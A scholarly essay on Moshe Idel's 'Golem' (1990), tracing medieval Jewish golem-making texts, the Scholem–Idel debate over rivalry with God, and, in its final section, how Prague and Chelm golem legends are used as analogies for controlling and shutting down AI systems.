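# Moshe Idel's "Golem" (1990) and the use of Jewish golem traditions in debates about AI

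## The golem texts and what Idel's book says about them

A golem, in medieval and later Jewish texts, is a human-shaped being that pious scholars make from earth by reciting combinations of Hebrew letters and names of God. Most people who have heard of golems know the one from Prague, which a late legend credits to Rabbi Judah Loew (died 1609), the Maharal. That legend took its full form only in the twentieth century. Writers on artificial intelligence and other new technologies mostly work from variants of it, as *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* in The New Atlantis points out. The older texts are few, short and obscure, and the golem has no job in any of the early ones.

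Moshe Idel's *Golem: Jewish Magical and Mystical Traditions on the Artificial Anthropoid* (1990) is the fullest history of the older material. Idel, an emeritus professor of Jewish thought at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote his doctorate on Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic who recited letter combinations to induce visions. Idel uses "anthropoid" as a neutral word for any artificially made human being, which lets him include texts in which the word "golem" never appears.

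The book has twenty chapters in four parts. The first part, on antiquity, covers parallels from outside Judaism, the *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Formation"), and the Talmud and Midrash, the rabbinic collections of law, legend and biblical interpretation. The medieval part takes up well over a third of the pages and goes school by school through Germany, northern France and the several branches of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical traditions that took shape from the late twelfth century. Two chapters on the Renaissance follow. The last part runs from Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi who is the subject of a golem legend, through Jewish law and Hasidism to modern literature. Three appendices discuss the golem and the Hebrew word for "image", the meanings of "golem", and whether some ancient Jews believed in a cosmic giant named Emet ("truth"). A later edition from the publisher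 KTAV adds three essays and has 462 pages.

According to KTAV's description of Idel's *Golem*, the book argues that the idea of the golem gave exceptional standing to a Jewish elite by crediting it with supernatural powers that came from a profound knowledge of Hebrew. This claim is about what the stories did for the people who told them, so it does not depend on whether anyone thought he had succeeded in making a man. Idel also thinks the techniques must have developed much earlier than the medieval manuscripts that record them, because the recipes vary so much that they must have had time to diverge. He returned to the medieval texts in the essay *Golems and God* (2003), adding material he had missed and defending the early date against other scholars.

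### The ancient sources

The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where the speaker thanks God for having shaped him in a hidden place. In the translation that Sefaria's *The Golem* uses, verse 16 reads, "Your eyes saw my unformed limbs". "My unformed limbs" translates the Hebrew *golmi*, "my golem", which means something like an embryo, a body not yet finished.

The rabbis of the Talmud applied the psalmist's word to Adam. One of them, Yochanan bar Hanina, described Adam's first day by the hour. God gathered the dust in the first hour, made it into a golem in the second, stretched out the limbs in the third and put in a soul in the fourth. By the sixth hour Adam was naming the animals. In a midrash on Genesis, the unfinished Adam is so large that he lies from one end of the world to the other. "Golem" in these texts means a stage in God's work, between dust and soul, and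 not something a human being makes.

The first human maker of a golem appears in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), in a story that does not use the word "golem." Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He cites a verse from Isaiah in which the people's sins separate them from God, apparently reasoning that a person without sin would be close enough to God to do what God does. As an example, the Talmud says that Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man, and when he got no answer, he told the man where he came from and ordered him to return to his dust.

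The episode is twenty-three words long in Aramaic, by The New Atlantis' count. It does not explain how or why Rava made the man, or why he sent him to a colleague. Emily Bilski, in *Jewish Mysticism* (2016), connects the man's silence with the verse about sin, so that makers who are not wholly righteous produce imperfect, mute creations. Her reading fits the order of the passage, though the Talmud does not state the connection.

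Even the meaning of Zeira's one line is uncertain. He says the man is from the *havrayya*, and translators differ over who they were. Sefaria's version has "the sages", and Idel's own translation, which Practical Kabbalah reprints, has "the pietists". In *Golems and God*, Idel glosses the same word as "magicians". Any moral drawn from the scene depends on the translation, because Zeira has recognised a colleague's handiwork if the *havrayya* are sages, but may be disposing of a piece of sorcery if they are magicians.

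The story of Rava's man is followed directly by one about a calf. Every Sabbath eve two rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, studied a book, and a calf (translated as "third-born" or "three years old") came into being for them, and they ate it. Some versions of the Talmud call the book *Sefer Yetzirah*, and others call it *Hilkhot Yetzirah*, "the laws of formation". Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern academic study of Kabbalah, wrote in the encyclopaedia entry that appears as Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem* that scholars dispute whether either title refers to the *Sefer Yetzirah* that survives. Idel observes that the Talmud connects the book with the calf and not with the man. Medieval readers extended the connection to the man, believing that Rava had also worked from *Sefer Yetzirah*.

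The surviving *Sefer Yetzirah* is short and cryptic, and scholars disagree sharply about when and where its author lived. Some read it only as an account of how the world began, while Scholem and Idel think it is concerned with magic. Its central idea is that God made the world out of the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. He engraved, carved, weighed, exchanged and combined them, and with them he formed the soul of everything that exists or will exist. Idel stresses that the letters are objects that God hews out of a primordial air and then arranges, whereas in Genesis God creates by speaking.

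The order of the letters matters in the system of *Sefer Yetzirah*. Ayin, nun and gimel spell the Hebrew word for "delight", but they spell "plague" when the ayin is moved to the end. At the end of *Sefer Yetzirah*, the patriarch Abraham repeats what God did. The text contains no instructions for making a man, but a reader who took Abraham's example seriously could look for them in the letter combinations.

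### Eleazar's ritual

According to Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, the earliest practical instructions for making a golem appear in medieval commentaries on *Sefer Yetzirah*, and Eleazar of Worms, who died around 1230, wrote one of the clearest. He was the last major scholar of the Ashkenazi Hasidim, a movement of Jewish pietists in the Rhineland and southern Germany. Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem* includes a translation of his instructions.

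Eleazar's first rule is that nobody may study *Sefer Yetzirah* alone; two or three people must study it together. He supports this with verses, among them "Two are better than one" and the line in Genesis about the souls that Abraham and his household "made" in Haran, which he takes literally. He adds that the Torah opens with the letter bet, which is also the numeral two. The participants purify themselves and put on white clothes.

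The makers then fetch virgin soil from a place in the mountains where no one has ever ploughed. They knead it with "living water", the biblical term for water from a spring or stream, and shape it into a body. Eleazar calls this body a *golem*, and Scholem thought Eleazar's circle was the first to give the word its fixed meaning of a man made by ritual.

The makers then go through the clay figure limb by limb, reciting over each part the combinations of its corresponding letter. Eleazar divides the alphabet, as *Sefer Yetzirah* does, into groups of three, seven and twelve letters. In the human body, the three correspond to the head, the middle and the lower part, the seven to the openings of the face, and the twelve to limbs and organs. The same letters also govern the elements, planets, constellations, days of the week and months.

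The combinations are pairs. Take a four-letter alphabet, A, B, C and D. A can go with B, C or D, B with C or D, and C with D, which makes six pairs. In general each of *n* letters can join *n* − 1 others, and since that counts AB and BA separately, the total has to be halved. For Hebrew:

22 × 21 / 2 = 231

These are the "231 gates". The arithmetic supports 231, and the figure appears in *Sefer Gematri'ot*, a collection from the circle of Judah the Pious, one of the founders of Eleazar's movement. Eleazar's own recipe, however, has 221. The two figures differ by one letter in Hebrew numerals, lamed for thirty against kaf for twenty, so 221 may be a copyist's error, but later guides to the ritual repeat it.

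Eleazar says little about the order of recitation. Practical Kabbalah's *Techniques for Creating a Golem* reconstructs two stages. To form the body, the makers combine each limb's letter with every other letter, then go through the whole table of pairs for that limb, then add the vowels. To bring the body to life, they combine the alphabet with the four letters of God's name, YHVH, and pronounce each result with every vowel. With 231 pairs for each of twenty-two parts of the body, there are 5,082 pairs, and five vowels bring that to 25,410, not counting the combinations with the divine name. At five seconds each, these would take about thirty-five hours to recite. Practical Kabbalah gives a similar figure for some of the methods, thirty-six hours or more without a break.

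The participants destroy the golem by reversing the procedure that made it. In Scholem's description of the medieval recipes, which covers more than Eleazar's, they walk around the figure "as in a dance" while reciting the letter combinations. When they walk the other way and recite the combinations in reverse order, the golem loses its life and sinks into the earth. Arithmetically, the backward recitation supplies the 231 reversed pairs, such as BA for AB, that the halving left out. In a simpler variant, combining aleph with the letters from bet to kaf makes the golem, and combining it with the letters from lamed to tav destroys it. In other texts, the word *emet* ("truth") is on the golem's forehead, and erasing the first letter leaves *met* ("dead").

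The use of companions, at least, predates Eleazar. In a midrash that Idel dates between the eighth and eleventh centuries, Abraham studies *Sefer Yetzirah* alone and understands nothing until a heavenly voice tells him to find a partner. He goes to Shem, the son of Noah, and after three years of study they know how to create a world. Rava also wants to study alone, but Zeira, who in the Talmud turns Rava's man back to dust, becomes his study partner. After three years a calf appears. They slaughter it to celebrate finishing the book, immediately forget everything they have learned, and need three more years to relearn it. Judah ben Barzillai of Barcelona was already quoting part of this midrash at the beginning of the twelfth century.

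Idel uses the midrash against Peter Schäfer, a historian of ancient Judaism who had sought the golem legend's origin in the German pietists' demand for purity. Idel is more convincing on the companions, since Judah ben Barzillai wrote before Eleazar was born. He is less convincing on the recipe because, by his own account, the midrash contains neither a figure of dust nor a requirement of purity, the parts of Eleazar's text that most resemble instructions. Idel also points to Arabic books of magic, older than the German pietists, that describe the making of artificial men. These books make an early Jewish technique more plausible, but nobody has produced a written one from before the Middle Ages.

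### What the medieval schools thought they were making

Eleazar and his circle used real earth, but scholars disagree about what they hoped to gain from the ritual. Scholem held that it marked the end of a course of study and produced an ecstatic experience. In his account, which Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* summarises, the golem dissolves into dust as soon as it exists. He took the technical instructions themselves as proof of ecstasy, which is a lot to infer from instructions about soil, water and pronunciation. The historian David Shyovitz, in a passage that Sefaria reproduces, gives more weight to the clay. In his reading, Eleazar thought of time, space and the human being as bodies, each built on the same letters, so a golem was a small world, and making a body was the purpose of the ritual. This reading stays closer to what Eleazar wrote.

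The German pietists thought a man made by humans fell short of the one God made. *Sefer ha-Tagi*, a work by Judah the Pious or one of his followers, describes righteous men who create a man using *Sefer Yetzirah*, but says he is unlike the man God created in his wisdom. Two centuries later, another German author, Shimshon ben Shmuel, accepted that such a creature had vitality but still classed it as dead, because no human maker could give it speech or knowledge of God.

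The main source for northern France is a commentary on *Sefer Yetzirah* written soon after 1250. Its author is unknown, and it circulated under the name of the tenth-century scholar Sa'adya. (Joseph Dan, who studied the group behind the commentary, places it in Germany; Idel argues for France.) The commentator retells the story of a golem made by the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, and takes an interest in the word on its forehead, *emet*. The last letters of three consecutive words in Genesis 2:3, where God finishes his work, spell the same word. Idel concludes that this author considered *emet* a name of God, which God pronounced over the completed creation. The golem bears that name and dies when it loses a letter, and Idel reads a difficult sentence as saying the same of Adam. On this reading, Adam and the golem are alike in being made, and only God is not.

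Abulafia and his followers in ecstatic Kabbalah continued to recite letters but largely lost interest in making a golem from clay. In *Golems and God* Idel describes their golem as spiritual, an alter ego that reveals itself to the person reciting. A text by Abulafia or someone very close to him describes a technique that still uses dust, but a "likeness" appears at the end. The risk also moved to the reciter. Abulafia warned that if a reciter mispronounces the letter governing a limb, that limb will shift from its place in his own body.

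Some of Abulafia's heirs took the idea further. Nathan ben Sa'adya Harar, who studied with him in Sicily, taught that a soul which cleaves to the divine intellect becomes a "man of God, creating worlds", and that Rava, who could not give his man a speaking soul, had not reached this stage. Isaac of Acre, whom Idel takes to be Nathan's student, turned this into a scale based on his belief in four worlds, which in descending order are Emanation, Creation, Formation and Making. He held that most makers can draw down only the animal soul, which comes from Formation and perishes with the body. He told his students that this is why Abraham named his work the Book of Formation. Jeremiah and Ben Sira had reached higher, so their golem could speak and reason. Isaac's scale ranks makers by the soul they can give a golem, and it is some of the best evidence for Idel's thesis about an elite with exceptional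 powers.

Theosophical Kabbalists read Rava's story as evidence about the *sefirot*, the ten powers or attributes through which God acts. An early fourteenth-century commentator explained that the righteous create worlds after cleaving to the *sefirah* named Righteousness or Foundation. The anonymous *Sefer ha-Ne'elam*, from the late thirteenth century, uses Rava's man to argue against murder. In its argument, human beings could not do what God does unless they contained all of his powers. Since Rava did create a man, human beings must contain those powers, and whoever kills a person therefore diminishes the *sefirot*.

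By the sixteenth century, Kabbalists had reversed the comparison. The school of Isaac Luria, the most influential Kabbalist of that century, taught that God produces the Primordial Man, a cosmic figure containing all the worlds, as a magician produces a golem. In *Liqqutim Hadashim*, Luria's disciple Hayim Vital used "golem" for a shapeless mass inside the divine light, made without clay or a human maker, from which the four worlds emanate. Idel notes in his addition to Scholem's encyclopaedia entry that other Kabbalists treated the golem as a product of astral magic or as a figure to visualise in different colours.

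The New Atlantis essay questions this sorting by school. It grants that Idel carefully documents dozens of discussions, but finds them so obscure that the differences may come from the imagination of individual authors. That is a fair worry about any single passage, but it is harder to defend for the whole group, because Idel can show that several writers used the same midrash and so were not simply inventing. Judah ben Barzillai quotes it in Barcelona, the French commentator cites it, and Abulafia apparently carried a copy from Barcelona to Italy. Because the midrash circulated across schools, however, Idel's labels are a better guide to an author's purpose in writing about golems than to his sources.

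## Was making a golem a challenge to God?

Gershom Scholem thought that making a golem was a challenge to God, or could easily become one. In a passage Idel quotes, he wrote that anyone who makes a golem is to some degree "competing with God's creation of Adam", and that the maker's creative power stands in a relation "of emulation or antagonism" to God's. Idel accepts the parallel with Adam but thinks rivalry mattered much less to the people who wrote about golems than it did to Scholem. Much of their disagreement concerns a single story in which the golem talks.

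### Scholem's reading

Scholem presented his main study of the golem in German at an Eranos conference in 1955. In his introduction to *Golem*, Idel suggests that Scholem concentrated on the "idea" of the golem because the audience could not follow close argument about Hebrew sources.

In Scholem's account, the maker's rivalry with God takes place in the maker's own mind. Since the early golems do no work and return to the earth almost at once, Scholem concluded that their purpose was "purely psychic", a phrase quoted in Jewish Review of Books. As Idel reconstructs the theory, the makers first shape a real body from dust, then enter an ecstatic state in which they inwardly experience its coming to life. They gain an awareness of creative power. Scholem can therefore hold that the golem never really lived and also that making one brought a man into competition with God, because the competition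 requires only the experience of creating.

In the midrash about the calf, the makers forget everything they have learned when they slaughter it. Scholem, in the encyclopaedia entry that Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, takes this to mean that such creation was for contemplation and not for use. The midrash can be read that way, but it does not state this moral, and a few lines earlier it says that two people who understand *Sefer Yetzirah* can make whatever they desire. Scholem was also not entirely consistent. In one essay he wrote that the purpose of the ritual was to breathe life into the golem, and Idel points out that this allows a more literal, magical reading.

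### The golem that asked to be unmade

The best evidence for Scholem comes later in the same midrash. Ben Sira, who wrote a book of wisdom in the second century BCE, wants to study *Sefer Yetzirah* alone. A voice tells him that two are better than one, so he goes to the prophet Jeremiah. Jeremiah had lived about four centuries earlier, but medieval legend made him Ben Sira's father. (Hebrew letters double as numerals, and one version of the story notes that "Ben Sira" and "son of Jeremiah" both add up to 323.)

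They study for three years, and a man comes into being. His forehead bears the words *YHWH Elohim emet*, from Jeremiah 10:10, which can mean "the Lord God is truth". He is using a knife to scrape away the aleph, the first letter of *emet*, which leaves *met*, "dead". Jeremiah asks him why.

The man answers with a parable. There was once a builder so skilled that people made him their king. Then others learned his trade, and the people deserted him for them. The man explains that God looked into *Sefer Yetzirah* and created the world, and all the creatures made him king. If Jeremiah and Ben Sira can do what God did, people will desert God for them. The two men ask what they should do. He tells them, "Turn backward," and becomes dust and ashes.

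Rava's man could not answer a question, while this one understands the consequences of his own existence better than his makers do. He is dangerous because he is so well made that a crowd might worship the men who made him, even though he has hurt no one and has no defects. Scholem connected the story with legends about idols that come to life through a divine name, though here the image itself warns against idolatry.

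Scholem also read the inscription as a sentence. Removing the aleph changes its meaning from "God is truth" to "God is dead", a phrase that here predates Nietzsche by some six centuries. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought Marx and Nietzsche had tried to put man in God's place, adopted this reading and argued that magic "presupposes the murder of God".

Idel rejects the translation that makes the three words from Jeremiah 10:10 on the golem's forehead a statement about God. He reads them as a list of God's names. Without its aleph, the last name becomes the word "dead", which describes the creature. He adds that in the parable, the builder's subjects abandon him, but he does not die.

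The second of these arguments is weak, because Nietzsche's phrase is also about people who have abandoned God. The difficulty with the first is that if *met* refers to the golem's own death, the word appears before he dies. He goes on talking after he cuts at the letter, and he turns to dust only after his makers have reversed their procedure.

Idel's reading fits *Sefer Gematri'ot* much better. Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic* dates the writing of this version to the end of the thirteenth century. In it, the man has only *emet* on his forehead, "as on the forehead of Adam". He explains that God erased one letter when he wanted to kill Adam. The man wants the same for himself and tells his makers never to create a man again, or people will go wrong as they did in the generation of Enosh, Adam's grandson. Rabbinic tradition blames that generation for the first idolatry. His makers recite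 the combinations backwards and erase the aleph, leaving *met* ("dead"), and he turns to ashes. Here "dead" can only refer to the man. By unmaking him, his makers also imitate what God did to Adam.

An anonymous Kabbalist of the mid-thirteenth century gives a third version in a short commentary on the four-letter name of God. The builder is now an architect who keeps his methods secret until two men persuade him to teach them. They quarrel with him, start their own business and take his customers by charging less. The golem warns that people will say there is no God in the world but Jeremiah and Ben Sira. This version supports Scholem's reading, because Jeremiah tears his clothes when he sees that the letter is gone. Jewish law requires this of a mourner, but also of someone who hears blasphemy.

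After the golem has returned to dust, Jeremiah draws a lesson that is missing from the midrash. He says these matters are worth studying to know the creator's power, but that one should study them "to comprehend and teach" and not to carry them out. The rabbis of the Talmud had applied the same rule to magic in general.

### Idel's reply

In *Golems and God*, Idel argues that the midrash joins two attitudes that do not belong together. The voice from heaven objects to Abraham and Ben Sira each studying alone, but lets them continue once they find partners, although their book teaches people how to create. Nobody in the midrash objects to the calf. The only objection to making a man comes from the golem, who worries about how other people will react and does not accuse Jeremiah and Ben Sira of wanting to rival God.

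Idel thinks the rule "study, but do not practise" was a later attempt to reconcile the two views. He also warns against treating the rule as simple hostility to magic. For example, the text by Abulafia or someone close to him explains in detail how to produce a "likeness" and only then forbids the reader to imitate the Creator's deed.

Idel's example of a maker who does compete with God is Simon Magus, the magician whom early Christian writers treated as an arch-heretic. In the *Recognitions*, an ancient Christian work, Simon boasts that he made a boy by turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh. He considers this a nobler achievement than God's, since God had only to work with earth. Simon relies on his own power, whereas Jeremiah and Ben Sira rely on a book, the same one that God consults in the midrash when he creates the world, as a builder consults a plan. Idel argues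 that a shared book reduces the conflict, because the power to create no longer belongs only to God or to the magician.

This reading fits most of the midrash, but it understates the warning from the heavenly voice. When Abraham sits down alone with *Sefer Yetzirah*, the voice asks, "Are you trying to set yourself up as my equal?" It then says that God alone is one, so Abraham needs a companion. The permission to study thus already includes a safeguard against rivalry with God. The golem takes the warning further, but the voice had already raised it.

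Idel believes that the golem's objection came from elsewhere, and suggests the *Nabatean Agriculture*, an Arabic book that Ibn Wahshiyya presented in the tenth century as a translation of a much older work. In it, a sorcerer made a man with perfect limbs who opened and closed his eyes but could not speak or think. The man ate nothing and lasted a year. The king then forbade the sorcerer to make another man, or an animal, because doing so might corrupt the faith of the masses, and told him to do something useful for them instead. Shem Tov ibn Falaquera, a thirteenth-century Jewish philosopher, summarised the story in Hebrew, and the surviving Arabic text confirms that his summary is reliable.

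Idel says that either the midrash borrowed from the Arabic book or both drew on an earlier source, and he finds it difficult to choose. The two stories share a striking idea, that a ban on making men protects the faith of ordinary people, but little else. In the Arabic story, the sorcerer's man is mute, the king imposes the ban, and there is no inscription or parable about builders. The midrash's author could also have found the basic worry in Jewish sources, such as a rabbinic legend Idel cites in which the angels see the newly created Adam and are ready to worship him.

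There is some irony in this, because Idel made his name partly by disputing Scholem's theory that Kabbalah began when Gnosticism, an ancient dualistic religion, penetrated rabbinic Judaism, as My Jewish Learning's *Challenging the Master* describes. In *Rabbinism versus Kabbalism*, Idel (1991) insisted that scholars should first examine the Kabbalists' own claims to ancient Jewish sources, and look to Gnosticism or elsewhere only when those claims had failed. The same caution would favour the legend of the angels over the Arabic story of the sorcerer. The parallel still deserves attention because the Arabic story contains an explicit ban on making another man, which the legend lacks. But it does not establish that fear of rivalry was foreign to the Jewish tradition.

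### The perfect maker

Idel's more important claim is that many Kabbalists were concerned instead with perfecting the person who makes the golem. His main source is Isaac of Acre, who set out his scale of souls in reply to a student who asked how "creation" differs from "formation". Isaac writes that the answer came to him while he was speaking.

Most makers on that scale can supply only an animal soul. Isaac says Jeremiah and Ben Sira did better because their own souls were perfect. They had reached the rank of Metatron and Sandalfon, two of the highest angels, so they could bring down a soul from the highest of the four worlds. Isaac doesn't mention a warning, although Idel finds that his work shows clear traces of the version that ends with one. In the midrash, the golem uses his power of speech to argue that nobody should have made him, but Isaac treats that power as a sign of how great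 the golem's makers were.

Idel concludes that Scholem's two options, emulation and antagonism, are incomplete because both assume a wide gap between the maker and God. A mystic who believes that his soul can cleave to God, or already contains divine powers, may think he is only using what is in him. Idel calls this the *via perfectionis*, the way of perfection. On this view, a golem is the outward result of a closeness to God that the maker has already achieved, so he has no reason to feel that he is overstepping.

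The Maharal, whom legend later credited with making the Prague golem, took a more cautious view of the same closeness. In his commentary on the Talmud, he wrote that Rava purified himself, studied the divine names, cleaved to God and then created a man. The Maharal argued that Rava could not give this man speech because no maker can produce his own equal, just as God cannot create another God. If he is right, no human can make the flawless man of the Jeremiah story, and the confusion that man feared cannot arise in quite that form.

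It is harder to say how many Kabbalists thought like Isaac. Besides Isaac, Idel relies on Isaac's teacher Nathan, *Sefer ha-Ne'elam* and an anonymous commentator, all from the decades around 1300. On the other side, the commentary on the divine name, the text from Abulafia's circle and a commentary by Meir ibn Avi Sahula all include the warning against practice. Idel rightly objects that the stories Scholem used are a small part of the literature on the golem, but he also calls the midrash that contains the first of them one of the most influential texts on the subject. His evidence refutes the idea that making a golem was always an act of rivalry with God, but it does not show that most medieval readers had no such worry.

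In his introduction, Idel suggests why the idea of rivalry appeals so much to modern readers. He argues that modern people fear their own creative powers because they feel cut off from God, whereas medieval mystics felt close to God and could aim higher. Jorge Luis Borges's poem *The Golem*, which Idel traces to Scholem's influence, fits this account, because its rabbi looks at his clumsy creature and regrets making it. But the same fear already appears in the parable of the builders, which was written before modern times.

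### When did the legend begin?

If the fear of rivalry entered the tradition from outside, it matters when the golem stories took shape and who told them. Peter Schäfer argued in *The Magic of the Golem* (1995) that the legend begins with the Ashkenazi Hasidim, the German pietists. His *The Golem in Berlin* (2016) sets out the reasoning behind this sort of view. He reads the Talmud's stories as satire. In his reading, only a sinless rabbi could create a world, no such rabbi exists, and the attempts produce only a man who cannot talk and a calf that the rabbis eat. The pietists, however, were convinced that they had the righteousness those rabbis lacked, so they did what the Talmud had mocked, in a ritual that served only to demonstrate their creative power. On this account the golem-makers were certainly emulating God. Schäfer writes in *Golem Variations* that anyone who knows the letters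 and their permutations can "imitate God".

In his 1995 article, Schäfer also tried to explain Eleazar's rule that two or three people must study together. He thought Eleazar had reversed a restriction in the Talmudic tractate Hagigah, where the rabbis forbid anyone to expound the work of creation before two listeners. Idel replies that Eleazar took the rule from the midrash about Abraham and his partner. He complains that Schäfer mentions Judah ben Barzillai but ignores the fuller version of the text that Judah quoted, and he says this invalidates Schäfer's theory.

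Judah's quotation, from early in the twelfth century, proves only that the portion he used is older than the German pietists. The earliest dated copies of the full text, with Jeremiah, the talking man and the builders, are from the 1280s. Idel assigns the whole text to the eighth to eleventh centuries for other reasons. He considers it a unified composition. It has no philosophical vocabulary, and it uses a parable about a king, a form that was common in midrash and rare later. But a later writer could have imitated the style, and Idel elsewhere treats the golem's speech as an addition that contradicts what comes before it. If he is right about the addition, Judah's quotation of one part cannot date the other. Adolph Jellinek, who first edited the text that Idel takes as the midrash's main source, dated that source to the twelfth century. If Jellinek was correct, the full midrash is later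 than Idel believes.

Schäfer's theory also has a weakness. Rashi, the French commentator who died in 1105, had already explained that the man in the Talmud was created through the divine name. Scholem usually placed the first golem technique in Eleazar's writings, but he admitted, in a remark on Rashi, that the underlying idea was widespread in ordinary rabbinic tradition. The belief that holy names could make a man is therefore securely older than the pietists, though surviving Jewish manuscripts do not establish that the instructions for doing it with soil and water also predate them.

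Other links in Idel's history are conjectures, and he usually says so. One is the common source behind the midrash and the *Nabatean Agriculture*. Another is a lost, longer story in which God wrote *emet* on Adam's forehead and later erased a letter. Idel knows of no rabbinic text that puts the word there. His closest parallel comes from Ephrem, a fourth-century Syriac Christian writer, who lists a crown and a "name" among the things Adam lost when he sinned.

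A few kinds of discovery would settle much of this. A copy of the builders' parable from before about 1150, or a quotation of it by an author known to have written before then, would show that the fear of rivalry circulated before the German pietists wrote. For the recipes, Idel needs a Jewish text older than Eleazar that tells its reader to take earth, shape it and recite letters over it. Either might turn up in a collection like the Cairo Genizah, a synagogue storeroom that preserved hundreds of thousands of medieval Jewish fragments. The Arabic connection would need more specific evidence, such as a run of shared wording or an intermediate version in which the king's ban and the builders appear together.

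## The golem as a lesson in controlling machines

On 17 June 1965, Gershom Scholem spoke at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. He had suggested naming it Golem Aleph, and Chaim Pekeris, who led the institute's computer project, had agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and justify the name. Scholem spoke largely in fun, but he compared the computer to the golem in detail. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* quotes the comparison at length.

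The old golem was made from combinations of the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, and the new one, the computer, works with combinations of 0 and 1. A computer can only handle what someone has translated into those two signs, but this restricts it little, because five signs in a row have thirty-two possible arrangements, enough to give every Hebrew letter its own. Scholem thought the old Kabbalists would have been glad of the simplification. Both golems also needed a source of energy, the name of God for the old one and electricity for the new one.

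Scholem then turned to the differences between the golem of Prague and the computer. The golem had a handsome human form, which the computer lacked. The golem grew, whereas engineers expected computers to shrink. Scholem also doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes. The new one seemed able "to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated the modern Kabbalists on this. He ended with a request to the new golem and its creator: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world."

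The film historian Cathy Gelbin, in *The Golem* (2021), considers the speech optimistic, an attempt to reclaim the golem from the Christian writers who had made it a symbol of Jewish decadence. Most of the speech fits that description, but the last line makes sense only if golems are dangerous. Scholem was drawing on two different golem traditions, taking the letters from the medieval texts he had spent years studying and the creature that might destroy the world from the Prague legend. That legend has no basis in the Maharal's life, as Scholem wrote in the encyclopaedia entry that Jewish Virtual Library reproduces.

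A year earlier Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had published *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). The book says very little about golems. Charles Rubin points out in The New Atlantis that Wiener illustrates what can go wrong between people and machines with the Black Mass, the *Arabian Nights*, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". In the last of these, a couple use a magic paw to wish for two hundred pounds, and receive the money as compensation for the death of their son. This story is a better warning about machines that do exactly what people ask than anything in the early golem texts.

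### The case for the warning

The Prague legend, in its usual form, is about a shutdown procedure. A rabbi makes a man of clay to do chores and brings him to life by putting the name of God in his mouth. Every Friday the rabbi takes the name out so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem goes on a rampage until the rabbi pulls the name out.

Much of this has a counterpart in AI. The golem is a strong helper, built for dull work and operated through symbols, and his owner depends on a precaution that somebody has to repeat every week. One lapse by a careful rabbi is enough to cause the accident, even if the golem hates no one and the rabbi isn't wicked. Many systems that people have to supervise can fail in the same way.

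The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* uses the example of a golem that carries out orders without common sense to introduce the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what people intend. The article asks how people can be sure that a machine has understood what they do not want as well as what they do, and whether they could turn it off in time, as Rabbi Loew did with his golem.

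Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the American advocacy group the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk in New York, Washington and San Francisco that the group released in March 2023 as *The AI Dilemma*. They proposed the name "Gollem-class AIs" for generative large language multimodal models, meaning systems that treat text, images and sound alike as language. Harris explained that in Jewish folklore inanimate objects suddenly gain capacities that nobody put into the clay. He added that he was not saying these systems had minds or goals of their own. They also set aside the scenario in which an AI improves itself until it outstrips humanity, and worried instead about companies racing to release products whose abilities the companies had not yet discovered.

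That is a reasonable worry, but golems illustrate it badly. In most of the texts, the makers get less than they hoped for, usually a man who cannot speak. The closest match is the medieval story of Jeremiah's golem, who unexpectedly argues that nobody should have made him, but Harris's description does not suggest that he had that story in mind.

### Where the runaway servant came from

According to Scholem's entry in Jewish Virtual Library, golems who serve their makers first appear in legends that German Jews told in the fifteenth century. In the seventeenth century, the scholar Joseph Delmedigo wrote that such stories were "told by all". Scholem traces dangerous, uncontrolled golems to legends about Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm, who died in 1583.

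Even Eliyahu's golem was harmless at first. Wikipedia's *Golem* quotes a Polish Kabbalist, writing between about 1630 and 1650, who had heard that the golem did hard work for the rabbi for a long time. Eliyahu then removed the divine name from it, for "a certain reason" that the Kabbalist does not specify, and it turned to dust.

Later versions of the golem story supplied a lesson about control. In a letter printed in 1674, the German Christian poet Christoph Arnold wrote that Polish Jews make golems for housework. As Gelbin recounts the letter, a golem starts out very small but grows a little every day until it is stronger than the people it lives with, who then become frightened and erase the aleph from the word *emet*. A man named Eliyahu waited too long, and his golem grew so tall that he could no longer easily reach the word. In the version Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the owner orders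 the golem to pull off his boots so that it will have to bend down. He rubs out the letter, but the clay falls on him and crushes him.

Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi descended from Eliyahu, also told the story, but in his version the golem only strikes its maker. Arnold may have added the death, or Emden may have left it out to spare his ancestor, but the surviving accounts do not show which.

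Writers on AI generally prefer the Prague story, in which the rabbi merely forgets to stop the golem, but the Chelm story has more to teach about control. Everyone in Arnold's letter knows that golems grow and how to stop them. But stopping one gets harder each day, and by the time Eliyahu is frightened enough to try, doing so is dangerous.

The Maharal came into the story late. Shnayer Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, found no Hebrew work from the sixteenth, seventeenth or eighteenth century that connects him with a golem. The Maharal's own voluminous writings do not mention one, and neither does his epitaph or the first full account of his life, which a Prague rabbi published in 1745. In a sermon of 1780, the Prague-born Talmudist Yedidiah Weil listed famous golem-makers as proof that golems had existed close to his own time. He named Eliyahu of Chelm and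 Avigdor Kara, a fifteenth-century rabbi of Prague, but not the Maharal.

Leiman also cites Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, who in 1615 answered a convert's charge that Jews made golems by sorcery. Aufhausen replied that Jews had lost the ability after the time of the Talmud, and that their golems in Germany were born to human mothers, playing on the Yiddish use of "golem" to mean a blockhead. He was defending his community and had reason to deny the charge, but he could hardly have said this in print if people remembered a golem in Prague twenty years before.

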